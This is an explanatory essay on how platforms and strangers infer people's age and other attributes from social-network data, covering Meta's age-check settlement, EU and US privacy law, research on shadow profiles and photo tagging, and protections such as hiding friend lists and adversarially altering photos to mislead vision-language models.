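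American law also complicates the search. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to inform parents and get their consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It generally applies to a service for all ages only when the company knows that a particular user is a child. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that, if the law applied, Meta had not met these requirements, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). What Meta knew about its under-13 users remained in dispute.

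A company that looks harder for children may therefore take on new legal duties because of what it learns. It also needs data about children to train a program to recognise them. In the August settlement, the participating attorneys general agreed not to sue Meta under COPPA over children's data that it keeps solely to improve how it finds and removes under-13s. In return, Meta must build and test a new program for this within a year, then set yearly targets for removing accounts and use the program to help meet them.

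The protection doesn't cover data that Meta uses for advertising, marketing or improving its algorithms. It also doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission, the main enforcer of COPPA. Other companies that want to train such a program can't rely on the protection.

Snap, TikTok and YouTube may face demands similar to Meta's. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payments depends partly on whether they come under comparable obligations, including age checks for users aged 13 to 17. Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that the measures will be truly effective only if its competitors take part.

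### Inference or documents

Inference has practical advantages over checking everyone's documents. Most users don't have to do anything, and it works on accounts that already exist. It can also find people like Ben, who don't intend to give their real age. And it doesn't require an ID, which teenagers often don't have. Their parents usually keep their passports and birth certificates.

Inference can't establish a date of birth. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposes broad age-verification mandates, argued in 2025 that an estimated range of 15 to 19 doesn't help a platform that has to know whether someone is 18. The platform may still need a document. Bhatia also wrote that facial age estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. People in these groups would have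 to show documents more often, and some wouldn't have any.

In the earlier example, suppose all 87,500 flagged users try a facial age check, which wrongly passes 10% of the teenagers and wrongly fails 20% of the adults. Then 4,000 teenagers get their adult accounts back, in addition to the 10,000 the program missed, and 9,500 adults still need to show an ID. Those adults are about 1% of the original million users, far fewer than if the platform had asked everyone for a document.

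Documents are more reliable, but collecting them creates a greater risk if the data leaks. A leaked age estimate may embarrass someone, but a leaked passport scan can help a criminal impersonate them, which was a risk for the 70,000 Discord users. A document also proves only the age of the person named on it. A teenager can use an older brother's ID unless the platform also compares the photo with the user's face, which requires collecting even more data.

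David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the settlement because it builds age checks into every product and requires Meta to collect more information from users of all ages. This would expose them to breaches and to government requests for their data. The settlement addresses part of the problem by requiring Meta to delete most of the data from an age check soon after the check. But Meta may keep the result, so Joanna's account could still be labeled "adult" long after the evidence is deleted.

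Inferring age seems a reasonable way to decide whose settings to restrict, provided that adults can easily correct mistakes. It is a weaker basis for closing an account. Identity documents make more sense as one way to settle a dispute than as a condition of joining, because far fewer people would have to hand them over.

Meta wants laws that require app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to apps, and says that 88% of American parents support this. In Australia, it has voluntarily begun using the age range that Apple provides. A single check for each phone would save users from proving their age to every app separately, and would shift much of the work and responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google. But apps would still receive the wrong age whenever a child used a parent's phone.

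## What inference means for people who disclose nothing

Joanna and Ben have accounts, but Sam, a hypothetical flatmate of Joanna's, has never joined a social network or accepted a platform's terms. Even so, his friends have his name and number in their phones, and some have let apps read their contacts. His friends also post pictures of him and write about him, and they tend to be similar to him.

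Privacy rules rely heavily on consent. A company explains what it wants to do with someone's data, and the person agrees, refuses or chooses a setting. This works reasonably well for data that people supply themselves. But if a company can already predict Sam's age from his friends' data, his refusal only withholds what he would have added. His friend Joanna's choices then affect his privacy as well as her own, even if she never thinks about him when she posts.

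The strength of this argument depends on how much a person's friends reveal about them and how much the person's own data would add. Researchers have measured both, but mostly for attributes other than age.

### Multi-party privacy

Multi-party privacy problems arise when other people hold and publish information about a person. Thomas, Grier and Nicol examined these problems on Facebook in *unFriendly* (2010). In one of their examples, Alice writes on her own page that she and Bob are skipping work to go to a bar at nine in the morning. She tags Bob, who has no control over who sees the post. In another, Alice writes about her relationship trouble on Bob's page, where his settings, rather than hers, determine who can read it.

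The researchers call such a case a privacy conflict and define it by comparing audiences. The owner of a page allows some audience to see an item, and each person mentioned in the item has an audience they would accept. There is a conflict unless

owner's audience ⊆ audience 1 ∩ audience 2 ∩ … ∩ audience n

where audience 1 is the one acceptable to the first person mentioned, and so on. Suppose Mia posts a public photo of Joanna, Tom and Priya. Tom doesn't mind who sees it, but Joanna and Priya each want only their own friends to. The photo suits everyone only if its audience is limited to people who are friends with both women. Since each extra person can only shrink the acceptable audience, a public group photo may well expose somebody against their wishes.

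Facebook had no setting for people to choose who could see others' mentions of them. The researchers assumed that people wanted the same privacy elsewhere as on their own pages. This is reasonable, but it means the count will include some mentions that nobody minded.

They collected about 83,000 profiles from two regional Facebook networks and searched the public ones for references to users with private profiles.

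| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Private profiles | 56% | 65% |
| Friendships exposed per private user | 42 | 23 |
| Messages exposed per private user | 54 | 43 |

Private users had an average of 96 exposed references each in one network and 66 in the other. The real numbers were probably higher, because the data covered only 35% of the users' friends. But only about a quarter of profiles had more than 50 references, so a heavily mentioned minority seems to have raised the averages.

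Thomas and colleagues tested what these references revealed by hiding the attributes on public profiles and trying to predict them. One program used the attributes of a person's friends, giving more weight to friends with many mutual friends or frequent messages. The other used the messages a person had written on friends' pages. The table shows the results for the quarter of users with the most references.

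| Attribute | Most common answer | From friends | From messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 61.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| Political views | 51.5% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Religion | 75.5% | 83.5% | 53.8% |
| Relationship status | 39.5% | 45.7% | 44.2% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 84%" is for religion, where always guessing the most common answer was right three times in four. Using information about friends improved the four predictions by five to eight percentage points, a modest gain. The better result for gender required messages that the users had written themselves, so we can infer little from it about Sam, who writes none.

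### Shadow profiles

A shadow profile contains information about someone that they never gave the platform. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) distinguish partial shadow profiles, which fill in what users chose to hide, from full ones, which describe people without an account. They mention a bug revealed in 2013 that suggested Facebook was storing people's email addresses and phone numbers from others' contact lists. Facebook replied that its members had submitted the data voluntarily.

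Predictions about people outside a social network are hard to check because those people have no profiles on it. The researchers addressed this problem by using data from Friendster, a social network that had closed. The Internet Archive had saved its public profiles, and the account numbers showed the order in which people had joined. The researchers could therefore choose an earlier date, treat everyone who joined later as a non-user, and compare predictions about them with the profiles they eventually created.

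In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) used such a historical test for sexual orientation and relationship status. He found that members' data and contact lists predicted both attributes for people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied each other.

Suppose Sam has 100 friends, 20% of them are on a network, and 20% of those share their contact lists. Four of the shared lists then include him. If both percentages double, 16 lists include him.

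Other researchers found similar leaks. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) could use information that Twitter users shared to predict where people outside Twitter lived. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) used members' friendships and email contacts to work out which non-members knew each other. Someone could therefore add Sam to a network of friends and connect him to another non-member without either of them doing anything.

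Everyone the Friendster test treated as a non-user later joined and filled in a profile. People who never join may be different, so the test's results may not apply to them.

Garcia also told Science News, in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, that his results show platforms could build such profiles, not that they are doing so. He used only the most basic public information, so a platform with more data might infer more accurately.

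### Predicting people from their contacts' posts

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) found that a platform can use the posts of a person's contacts alone to reach 95% of the possible accuracy in predicting that person.

The researchers studied about 31 million tweets from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each had mentioned most. They measured how well earlier tweets could predict a user's next word by looking for runs of words in the user's tweets that had already appeared in those accounts' tweets. Longer matches mean that the accounts' tweets contain more information about what the user will write.

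From the matches, the researchers calculated entropy, the uncertainty about the next word, measured in bits. An entropy of h bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^h equally likely words. The typical entropy was 6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 64 words, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 in an average user's vocabulary. Another formula converts entropy into predictability, the highest success rate any program could achieve. The researchers extended the trend beyond 15 contacts to estimate its limit.

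| Tweets available | Limit on predictability |
|---|---|
| The contacts' and the user's own | 64.0% |
| The contacts' only | 60.8% |
| Strangers' only | 51.2% |

The 95% is 60.8 divided by 64.0. By the same calculation, tweets from strangers provide 80%, since everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. Real contacts therefore add 15 percentage points over strangers, which is less than the 95% suggests but more than the 5 points the user's own tweets add afterwards. With eight or nine contacts, their tweets already made the user as predictable as the user's own tweets did.

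Bagrow and colleagues conclude that, in principle, one could profile people who have left a platform or never joined. Their data doesn't quite show this. They predicted words rather than attributes such as age or religion, and everyone in their sample tweeted for at least a year. They also identified each user's contacts from that user's own tweets, so a platform would have to find Sam's contacts some other way. The researchers acknowledge that a person's friends may write differently once the person has left.

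Prediction may not require information from a user's friends. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues later compared Twitter users' friends with "non-social colocators", people who overlap with a user but have no social tie to them. Friends were generally more informative, but several colocators together could sometimes predict a user better than a small number of friends could. Sam couldn't avoid that kind of prediction by choosing discreet friends.

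### Who stays hard to infer

Personal attributes are harder to infer for people with few contacts on a network, as both the Friendster and Twitter studies found. They are also harder to infer for people who differ from their friends, such as Joanna's grandmother, and for people in small minorities. Sarigol and colleagues took Friendster users who had stated their orientation, hid it for some of them, and had a program predict it. When the program labelled a woman gay, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2% to 4% of the gay women.

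Hiding information can also work. Nearly half of the New York Facebook users who hid their age, school year and friend list had too few recoverable friends for an estimate. Individual choices therefore still matter, though less than people assume, and how much they matter depends on the person's friends.

A program that is accurate on average can also be consistently wrong about one person. Suppose Joanna's colleague has left the religion she grew up in, but most of her friends still belong to it. A program that guesses religion from friends may be right for 84% of people with friends like hers, but it will be wrong about her every time, and more confident if she adds more of those friends.

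A program's errors may be especially common among people who disclose nothing. Suppose it labels 100 people religious and is right about 84. A quarter of those 84 hide their religion, but half of the other 16 hide that they have none, because they have more reason to. The program is then wrong about 8 of the 29 people who disclose nothing, or about 28%, compared with 16% of the whole group.

| | Religious | Not religious | Program correct |
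|---|---|---|---|
| State it | 63 | 8 | 89% |
| Hide it | 21 | 8 | 72% |

Researchers can usually test only people who state the attribute, so they would report 89%, even though the figure would be 72% for the people whose privacy is at stake.

### When the inference is right

Correct inferences can expose people to unwanted attention, targeted advertising and fraud. The evidence is best for advertising. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) found that Facebook had labelled more than 73% of its EU users, or about 40% of the EU's population, with at least one interest that the researchers considered sensitive. Advertisers could use these labels to choose their audiences. The paper does not show what happened to anyone as a result of the labelling. An interest label can also be misleading, since someone may read about a religion without belonging to it.

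A platform's inferences can reach outsiders. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) found that an advertiser could learn what Facebook had inferred about a particular person, including income, relationship status and age to within one year. That person might never have told Facebook any of it. The experiment involved the researchers' friends and people who had unfriended them for the purpose.

Friedland, Maier and colleagues (2011), in *Sherlock Holmes's Evil Twin*, cite an experiment in which phishing messages worked significantly better when they used the victim's social connections. This supports part of the argument about fraud, but it doesn't show how often criminals infer such details, since many people publish them anyway.

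In their main example, which is fictional, Eve searches social networks for employees whose money troubles or affairs might make them willing to reveal company secrets. Most of her program's guesses are wrong, but she can check each one in a minute, so even a 1% success rate gives her three or four candidates a day. A method can therefore be far too unreliable to judge anyone fairly and still be useful to someone looking for a few victims. Checking its guesses also means that a stranger looks into the private lives of the people it wrongly flagged.

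### When the inference is wrong

A wrong inference can lead a company to treat someone as something they are not. Age checks provide the clearest real examples. An adult whom a platform mistakes for a teenager loses features or has to prove their age. A wrong guess about religion, health or sexual orientation could do much more damage, but the evidence for this is mainly plausible scenarios. The count of Facebook's sensitive labels doesn't distinguish accurate labels from mistaken ones.

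People who disclose nothing have particular difficulty correcting wrong inferences about themselves. If a platform had the wrong age for Joanna, she could notice the error and correct it in her settings. Sam has no settings and would probably never see the error, and to correct it he would have to reveal the fact he wanted to keep private.

Errors can also protect people. If a stranger's program places Sam in the wrong city, the stranger will look for him there.

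### How false ages exposed truthful classmates

Ben's false birth date also affects other people. In 2012, Facebook showed strangers very little about users registered as under 18, and never their school or friend list. Schoolchildren like Ben, whose false birth dates registered them as adults, lost these protections. If such a child's friend list was public, it could include classmates who had given their real ages.

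In *The High-School Profiling Attack*, Dey, Ding and Ross measured the effect at a small private school in the United States. They checked their results against the school's student lists, which they had obtained confidentially. They found Facebook accounts for 325 of the roughly 360 students.

Using public information, the researchers produced a list of 400 likely students. It included 272 of the 325 students, or 84%, and gave the correct school year for 250 of them. School year is a fairly good indicator of birth year. The other 128 people, almost a third of the list, were not current students, though about half were former students. Only 112 of the 325 students had public friend lists, so many of the students on the list had hidden theirs or had never been able to show one.

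The study showed that a stranger could assemble such a list. The dangers it discusses, including stalking, personalised scams and sales to data brokers, are serious but hypothetical. The researchers told Facebook and Google about the problem in October 2012.

Dey, Ding and Ross argued that COPPA, the American children's privacy law, was indirectly to blame. Platforms ban under-13s to avoid its requirements, which encourages children to lie about their age. According to NYU-Poly's *Online Privacy Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing*, calculations for three schools suggested that strangers would discover significantly fewer students without the law. That result depends on children being honest if they had no age limit to get around, and some would probably still claim to be adults. The researchers wanted governments to keep protecting children, but to consider leaks to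 third parties when writing such laws.

The study also complicates the privacy objection to inferring users' ages. If Meta correctly infers that Ben is 15 and makes his account private, it intrudes on his privacy but may improve his classmates'.

### What users expect and accept

Many users already expect AI to infer things about them. In *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in China discussed what AI models could learn from videos on social media. Fourteen mentioned location, and 13 mentioned basic facts such as age and gender. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street from a photo of a pigeon.

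Eight participants worried that someone could identify or harass them, and seven feared that companies or criminals would misuse the information. One also worried that filming near a religious landmark might lead a model to infer the wrong religion and nationality, and that the mistake could reach other people. But the same participant said that a wrong guess about a landmark had "protected my privacy".

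The participants didn't reject inference altogether, and were more willing to reveal information when they got something useful in return and kept control of what they revealed, especially details that could identify them. Ten wanted platforms to help by automatically detecting private details. Others had more or less given up on protecting their privacy. One said that hiding information in a video takes so much effort that many people surrender part of their privacy.

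The interviews were short, and the small group of participants, mostly students, described fears rather than harms. They were all discussing videos that users choose to post. Those users accept some risk in exchange for the benefits of posting. Sam can't make that trade, because his friends get the benefits while he bears some of the risk.

### Inferred attributes under EU law

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restates. Information counts even if the person didn't supply it and even if it is false. If a company records "probably 27" beside Joanna's name, that guess is her personal data whether or not it is right.

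Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific justification, such as explicit consent, to use these data. Age is not one of these categories, so an inferred age gets only ordinary protection.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, and an ethics commission was to publish the declaration online. Readers could have deduced his sexual orientation from his partner's name, so the Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data.

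In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), the Court added that the stricter rules apply even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. The limits of this approach are less clear, since almost any friend list could reveal something sensitive to someone who studied it.

In 2025, the European Commission drafted a much narrower rule. The leaked draft would have protected only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. It would have covered a statement such as "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to a health clinic. Mondaq reported that the Commission removed this change before publishing its proposal in November. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, was "quite relieved", according to Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data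 scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025).

The published proposal would still let some sensitive data stay in AI systems if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) argues that this would weaken the protection of inferred data too. The Commission also wanted information to count as personal data only for companies that could realistically identify the person. A company with Sam's phone number but not his name might then have argued that the number wasn't personal data for that company. IAPP reported that EU data protection authorities warned the new definition would probably increase legal uncertainty.

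The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the current rules still apply.

The AI Act adds a narrower ban, in force since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions, including some for law enforcement. It doesn't cover estimating age or gender from a face. It also doesn't cover inferring someone's politics from their friends, tags or comments, because these aren't biometric data, although the GDPR still applies.

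### California's rules

California's privacy law, the CCPA, lists inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences when a resident asks for their data, even if the business drew the inferences from public information. Businesses don't have to reveal trade secrets, such as how their software works.

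The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. A Californian can have a platform delete the photos she uploaded, subject to exceptions. A platform could refuse to delete what it had learned about Sam from his friends, because he supplied none of it.

### What someone without an account can demand

If Sam lives in the EU, he has the same basic rights over his data as a user has. He can ask a platform whether it holds anything about him, get a copy, including any recorded inferences, and have mistakes corrected. He can also object to some uses and sometimes have the data erased. A company that gets his data from other people generally has to tell him, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

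To use these rights, Sam may have to give a platform information he had withheld, because it can't find him in its records without details such as his name, phone number or email address. If the platform deletes his number, a friend may put it back by uploading a contact list the next day.

The rights also apply only to data that a company holds. If a platform has never estimated Sam's age, there is no estimate for him to see or delete, even if the platform could quickly produce one from his friends' profiles. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so he has little claim under it against an acquaintance who works out his age from birthday photos and keeps the answer private.

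## Protections and their limits

Joanna can control what her own profile shows, but most of the evidence about her is on other people's profiles. Her settings are still worth using, because they take little effort and remove the most direct evidence. If she hides her birth date and the year she left school, a stranger can no longer read her age off her profile or calculate it to within a year or so. If she hides the birth date from her friends too, the network can't remind them to post greetings, some of which would mention her age.

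A user who hides her friend list removes the easiest way to find her old classmates. But her name stays in her friends' public lists, so reverse friend lookup may still recover enough of her own list to estimate her age. It did so for just over half of the New York users who had hidden everything.

Default settings protect far more people than optional ones do. After Facebook changed its defaults, far fewer New York users showed their age to strangers, and most of those who stopped showing it had probably never touched the setting.

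Facebook had no setting to hide some profile information. Its 2016 help page, *Basic Privacy Settings & Tools*, lists name, gender and profile picture as public for everyone. Users can avoid showing their face by choosing a picture of a landscape or a cat, though old friends may then have trouble finding them.

### Reviewing and removing tags

Facebook's two review settings are easy to confuse. Timeline review lets users decide whether posts that tag them appear on their own profiles. Tag review lets them approve tags that other people add to their posts. Neither setting stops a friend from tagging them in a photo that the friend posts. Even if they keep the photo off their profiles, the friend's audience can still see it in feeds and search results.

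Removing the tag does more because it deletes the link from the photo to Joanna's profile. The photo then no longer adds to her photo-tag network or gives a face recognition program a named example of her face. But the photo stays up, with the audience Mia chose. It still shows Joanna's face, the friends beside her and the number on the cake, and the comments may still mention her name. A program that has learnt her face from other tagged photos can recognise her in this one. Facebook advises people who want a photo taken down to ask the person who posted it.

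*Face/Off*, by Ilia, Polakis and colleagues, cites research in which people worried that untagging themselves or asking for a photo's removal would cause tension. Some put up with the photo instead.

Untagging doesn't help people in photos where nobody tagged them. Ilia and colleagues inspected 2,000 photos belonging to 128 Facebook users and their friends, and counted an average of 3.62 recognisable faces but only 1.16 tags per photo. About two thirds of the faces were therefore untagged, and the people shown may not have known that the photo existed. The share of untagged faces across all photos was probably higher, because every photo in the sample had at least one tag.

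Restricting photos to the uploader's friends can still expose the person tagged to strangers, since the two don't have all the same friends. Even if every uploader had chosen "friends only", 92% of the participants could have seen tagged photos of people they weren't connected to. On average, each of these participants could have seen 647 such photos, showing 169 different strangers.

### Hiding a friendship from both sides

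Dey and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for reverse friend lookup. When a user hid her friend list, Facebook would also remove her from all her friends' public lists.

Facebook doesn't seem to have adopted it. Make Tech Easier's *How to Hide Your Facebook Friends List from Others* and Trusted Reviews' *How to make your friends list private on Facebook* both warn that users who hide their list will still appear in the list of any friend who leaves theirs public.

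The proposal would make a large difference. At present, strangers can see a friendship unless both friends hide their lists. Under the proposal, they could see it only if neither friend did. If a share h of users hide their lists, and friends decide independently, the visible share of friendships falls from 1 − h² to (1 − h)². Here is the result for the shares of New Yorkers who hid their lists in 2010 and 2011:

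| Users who hide their list | Friendships visible now | Visible under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (March 2010) | 97% | 69% |
| 53% (June 2011) | 72% | 22% |

A stranger could no longer learn anything about Joanna from the friend lists, but photo tags, greetings and comments would still show many of the same friendships. The drawback is that friends like Tom could no longer show everyone their full lists, which they may want to do.

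### Letting each person decide who sees their face

A group photo normally has one audience, which the uploader chooses. In 2015, Ilia and colleagues proposed giving each face its own audience:

1. When Mia uploads a photo, face recognition compares the faces in it with those of her friends, then with friends of the other people shown.
2. The system notifies everyone it recognises, and each person chooses who may see their face. Until they choose, the face stays hidden.
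3. The system stores a blurred patch for each face.
4. When someone opens the photo, the system looks up which faces that viewer may see and covers the rest with the patches.

If Tom lets everyone see his face in a photo and Joanna lets only her friends see hers, a stranger sees Tom's face but Joanna's is blurred. The people in the photo don't have to agree on a single audience. Preparing a photo for a viewer took about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

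To test the blurring, the researchers showed 34 people photos of their own Facebook friends, with one friend's face hidden in each. In the 448 photos that participants didn't remember seeing before, they named the right friend in 12.6%, a wrong one in 4.6%, and no one in 82.7%. The study's headline result, that blurring prevented identification in 87.35% of photos, includes both those where participants gave a wrong name and those where they gave none.

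Other people in the photo led to two thirds of the correct answers. Hair or body shape accounted for another 20%, and clothes for 14%. Blurring a face leaves all of these clues in place.

The 87.35% figure may be too optimistic. Participants could decline to guess, and the researchers didn't report how often participants could name the same friends with their faces visible. Participants in the wider study had 344 Facebook friends on average and probably would not have recognised all of them. Ilia and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people were good at recognising friends with unclear faces when they could choose from six names. Someone who knows who was at Mia's party has a similar shortlist. On the other hand, the participants knew that the hidden person was a friend, which a real viewer often wouldn't.

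The test also doesn't measure whether blurring hides age. A stranger who can't identify a blurred woman may still see that she is a young adult in a nurse's uniform.

The main drawback is that the platform has to recognise everyone's face to hide it, and Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021. The method also can't recognise Sam, who has no account. The platform would have to hide every unknown face or let the uploader decide, as uploaders already do.

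### Adding noise to public data

A user can also cause an inference program to give wrong results by changing a few pieces of public data. Jia and Gong (2018) tested this in *AttriGuard* using ratings of Android apps, from which a program can infer the city where someone has lived.

In the first, it trains its own program to infer cities from ratings. For each possible city, it then looks for the fewest ratings it could add or change to make the program infer that city. Suppose the program correctly infers from Joanna's ratings that she lives in Leeds. Leeds then requires no changes, while York might require three and Hull six.

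In the second phase, the software picks one of these cities at random and makes the corresponding changes. It sets the probabilities as close as it can to a chosen target, such as each city's share of all users, without exceeding a limit on the average number of changes. With probabilities of 50% for Leeds, 30% for York and 20% for Hull, the average is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.1 changed ratings

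The software doesn't need information about where Joanna really lives. The random choice also makes the changes harder to reverse. If the software always replaced "Leeds" with "York", an attacker who knew this could change "York" back to "Leeds".

Jia and Gong used data on 16,238 people and 25 cities. Without protection, a neural network inferred the right city for 39% of the test users. Changing about four ratings per person reduced this to around 10%, no better than always guessing the most common city. Accuracy stayed below 15% even when the attacker's program was of a different type from the one the protection was built against and had learnt from entirely different users.

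Four changes are a lot for someone who has rated only 23 apps, the average in the data. Some of the new ratings would be for apps the person had never used, which would mislead other customers and make the person's own recommendations worse. The protection still worked when Jia and Gong tried one way of detecting and removing the false ratings, but they acknowledge that better detection might defeat it. An attacker who saved the ratings before the change could also compare the two versions to find what was changed.

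They also didn't test the method on age or friendships. Joanna could like a few pages popular with 40-year-olds, but she can't easily add 40-year-old classmates.

### Changing the pixels of a photo

Small changes to a photo can mislead a vision-language model while leaving the photo recognisable to people. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Protection software calculates how raising or lowering each value would affect the model, shifts each one slightly in the direction that better misleads it, and repeats this many times. The software keeps the total change to each value within a fixed limit, often 8.

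Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025), in *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, use this technique to make a model see something harmless. Their software, ChainShield, chooses the change δ to a photo x that maximises

f(x + δ) · f(t), with no value in δ larger than the limit

Here t is an unrelated picture, which in the tests showed sheep beside a brick building, and f is the list of numbers the model converts an image into. A larger product means the model treats the protected photo more like the sheep picture. One model described an unprotected picture as a woman with a butterfly tattoo on her back. After the change, it described the picture as a group of sheep in a field.

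The table shows how often four of the six models tested revealed a celebrity's name, a car's make or number plate, or a tattoo, before and after protection.

| Model | Celebrities | Cars | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 50.3% → 0.1% | 67.9% → 0.8% | 85.4% → 3.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8% → 0.1% | 41.9% → 14.2% | 66.9% → 6.7% |
| PaliGemma | 17.9% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 13.8% | 41.0% → 19.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0% → 3.8% | 23.9% → 13.3% | 30.9% → 12.5% |

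ChainShield worked extremely well on BLIP-2 and much less well on LLaVA. The test didn't cover age.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, did include age. They wanted models to decline private questions about a photo but still answer ordinary ones, so that a platform's search and recommendations would keep working. Their software therefore minimises two quantities at once. One, weighted 0.6, pushes the model towards answers such as "unknown" on private questions, and the other, weighted 0.4, pushes it away from such answers on everything else.

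| Model | Private questions answered | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77% → 24% | 95% → 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% → 14% | 97% → 95% |
| Otter | 93% → 25% | 93% → 89% |

For photos without people in them, the protection cut the share of age questions that got an answer from 97% to 15%. The share for occupation fell less, from 93% to 32%, perhaps because tools and work clothes are strong clues. These figures include incorrect answers, so they don't show how much accurate information the protection removed. The protection was also weaker against questions that the software hadn't used while altering the photo, and InstructBLIP answered 32% of those.

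### The cost to the picture, and other models

Fan and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 6, and the protected photos stayed close to the originals. ChainShield used a limit of 8 for most models but needed 16 for MiniGPT-4 and PaliGemma. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, the photos protected against these two models scored between 0.26 and 0.30, which seems high for changes that Liu and colleagues call imperceptible.

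The bigger problem is that the software needs access to the inner workings of the model it is meant to mislead, and Joanna can't know which model a stranger will use. Fan and colleagues found that protection designed for one model hardly worked on others. ChainShield did better between related models. Protecting photos against one version of BLIP-2 reduced leaks by 87% on another version and 84% on MiniGPT-4, but by only 29% on LLaVA.

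Liu and colleagues also tried these photos on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model that is now several generations old and whose workings they couldn't see. With a limit of 8, leaks in answer to general questions fell by 13%. Raising the limit to 24 increased the reduction to 45% but visibly damaged the photos.

A more recent method, *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), reduced mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and weight by up to 85.9% on the models it was built for. The model with the largest reduction also fell from 60.6% to 45.5% on a general test of questions about images. On seven other models, including commercial ones, PrivMark reduced disclosures by 2 to 37 percentage points more than random noise of the same strength did.

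In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead make a model decline every question about a photo. This is safer if Joanna can't predict the questions, but it could also stop software from describing the photo to a blind friend. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) proposes letting chosen viewers recover the original, which is one way to avoid this problem.

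Attackers can also try to counter these protections. Shao and colleagues tested three ways to do so, including adding noise to the photo and training a model on protected images. Each partly undid the protection but reduced accuracy or speed. Liu and colleagues warn that compression, which social networks routinely apply to uploaded photos, might also weaken ChainShield.

The attacker also has more time than Joanna. She has to choose the changes before she posts a photo, but a stranger can save it and try again with every new model. Since she rarely posts, the software would mostly have to run on her friends' phones.

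### Refusals and limits on scraping

Companies that run AI models can train them to decline personal questions, which protects even people who have never heard of these tools. Refusal rates vary widely between models. Xing and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of direct questions about attributes such as age or race in unprotected photos, while Qwen2.5-VL refused 9% and InternVL3 refused 53.7%. A model's description of a picture may also include someone's age even when the user didn't ask for it.

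Commercial services can also limit how many photos a customer submits, and may notice someone analysing thousands of strangers. Nobody can impose such limits on someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Shao and colleagues therefore consider downloadable models the greater threat for large-scale analysis.

Platforms can also limit scraping, the automatic collection of pages. They can require visitors to log in, cap the number of profiles an account may view and block accounts that appear to be automated. At a hypothetical cap of 1,000 profiles a day, one account would need about four years to collect the 1.47 million New York profiles, but someone interested only in Joanna could view all her friends' profiles in a day. Scraping limits therefore protect well against mass profiling but poorly against an acquaintance with a grudge. They also hinder researchers who measure these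 risks.

### Strangers and the platform

Most of these protections work by restricting what other people can see, so they do nothing about the platform's own copy.

| Protection | Against a stranger | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding birth date and school year | Removes the most direct evidence | None |
| Hiding the friend list | Works if enough friends hide theirs | None |
| Untagging | Removes the name, leaves the photo | Little, since the photo remains |
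| Hiding friendships from both sides | Would defeat reverse friend lookup | None |
| Face-level access control | Hides the face, leaves the scene | None, and needs more face recognition |
| Noise in public data | Good in the one test on city | Doubtful, since it can log the changes |
| Altered pixels | Good against the intended model, weaker against others | Doubtful, since it has other evidence |
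| Scraping limits | Good against mass collection | None |

The easy measures at the top help Joanna most against a stranger, particularly if her closest friends use them too. They won't stop a patient person who has a few tagged photos.

No privacy setting protects a user much from the platform itself. Altering the pixels in her photos might mislead the platform's image software, but the platform would still have her friendships, her activity and the birth date she entered. It could also train its software on altered photos. Her legal rights help mostly after the platform has had the chance to use her data.

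The platform can't use evidence it never receives. If Mia sends the birthday pictures through an end-to-end encrypted chat, which the service's operator can't read, Joanna's friends can still see them, but Mia loses the likes and comments she would have got for posting them.
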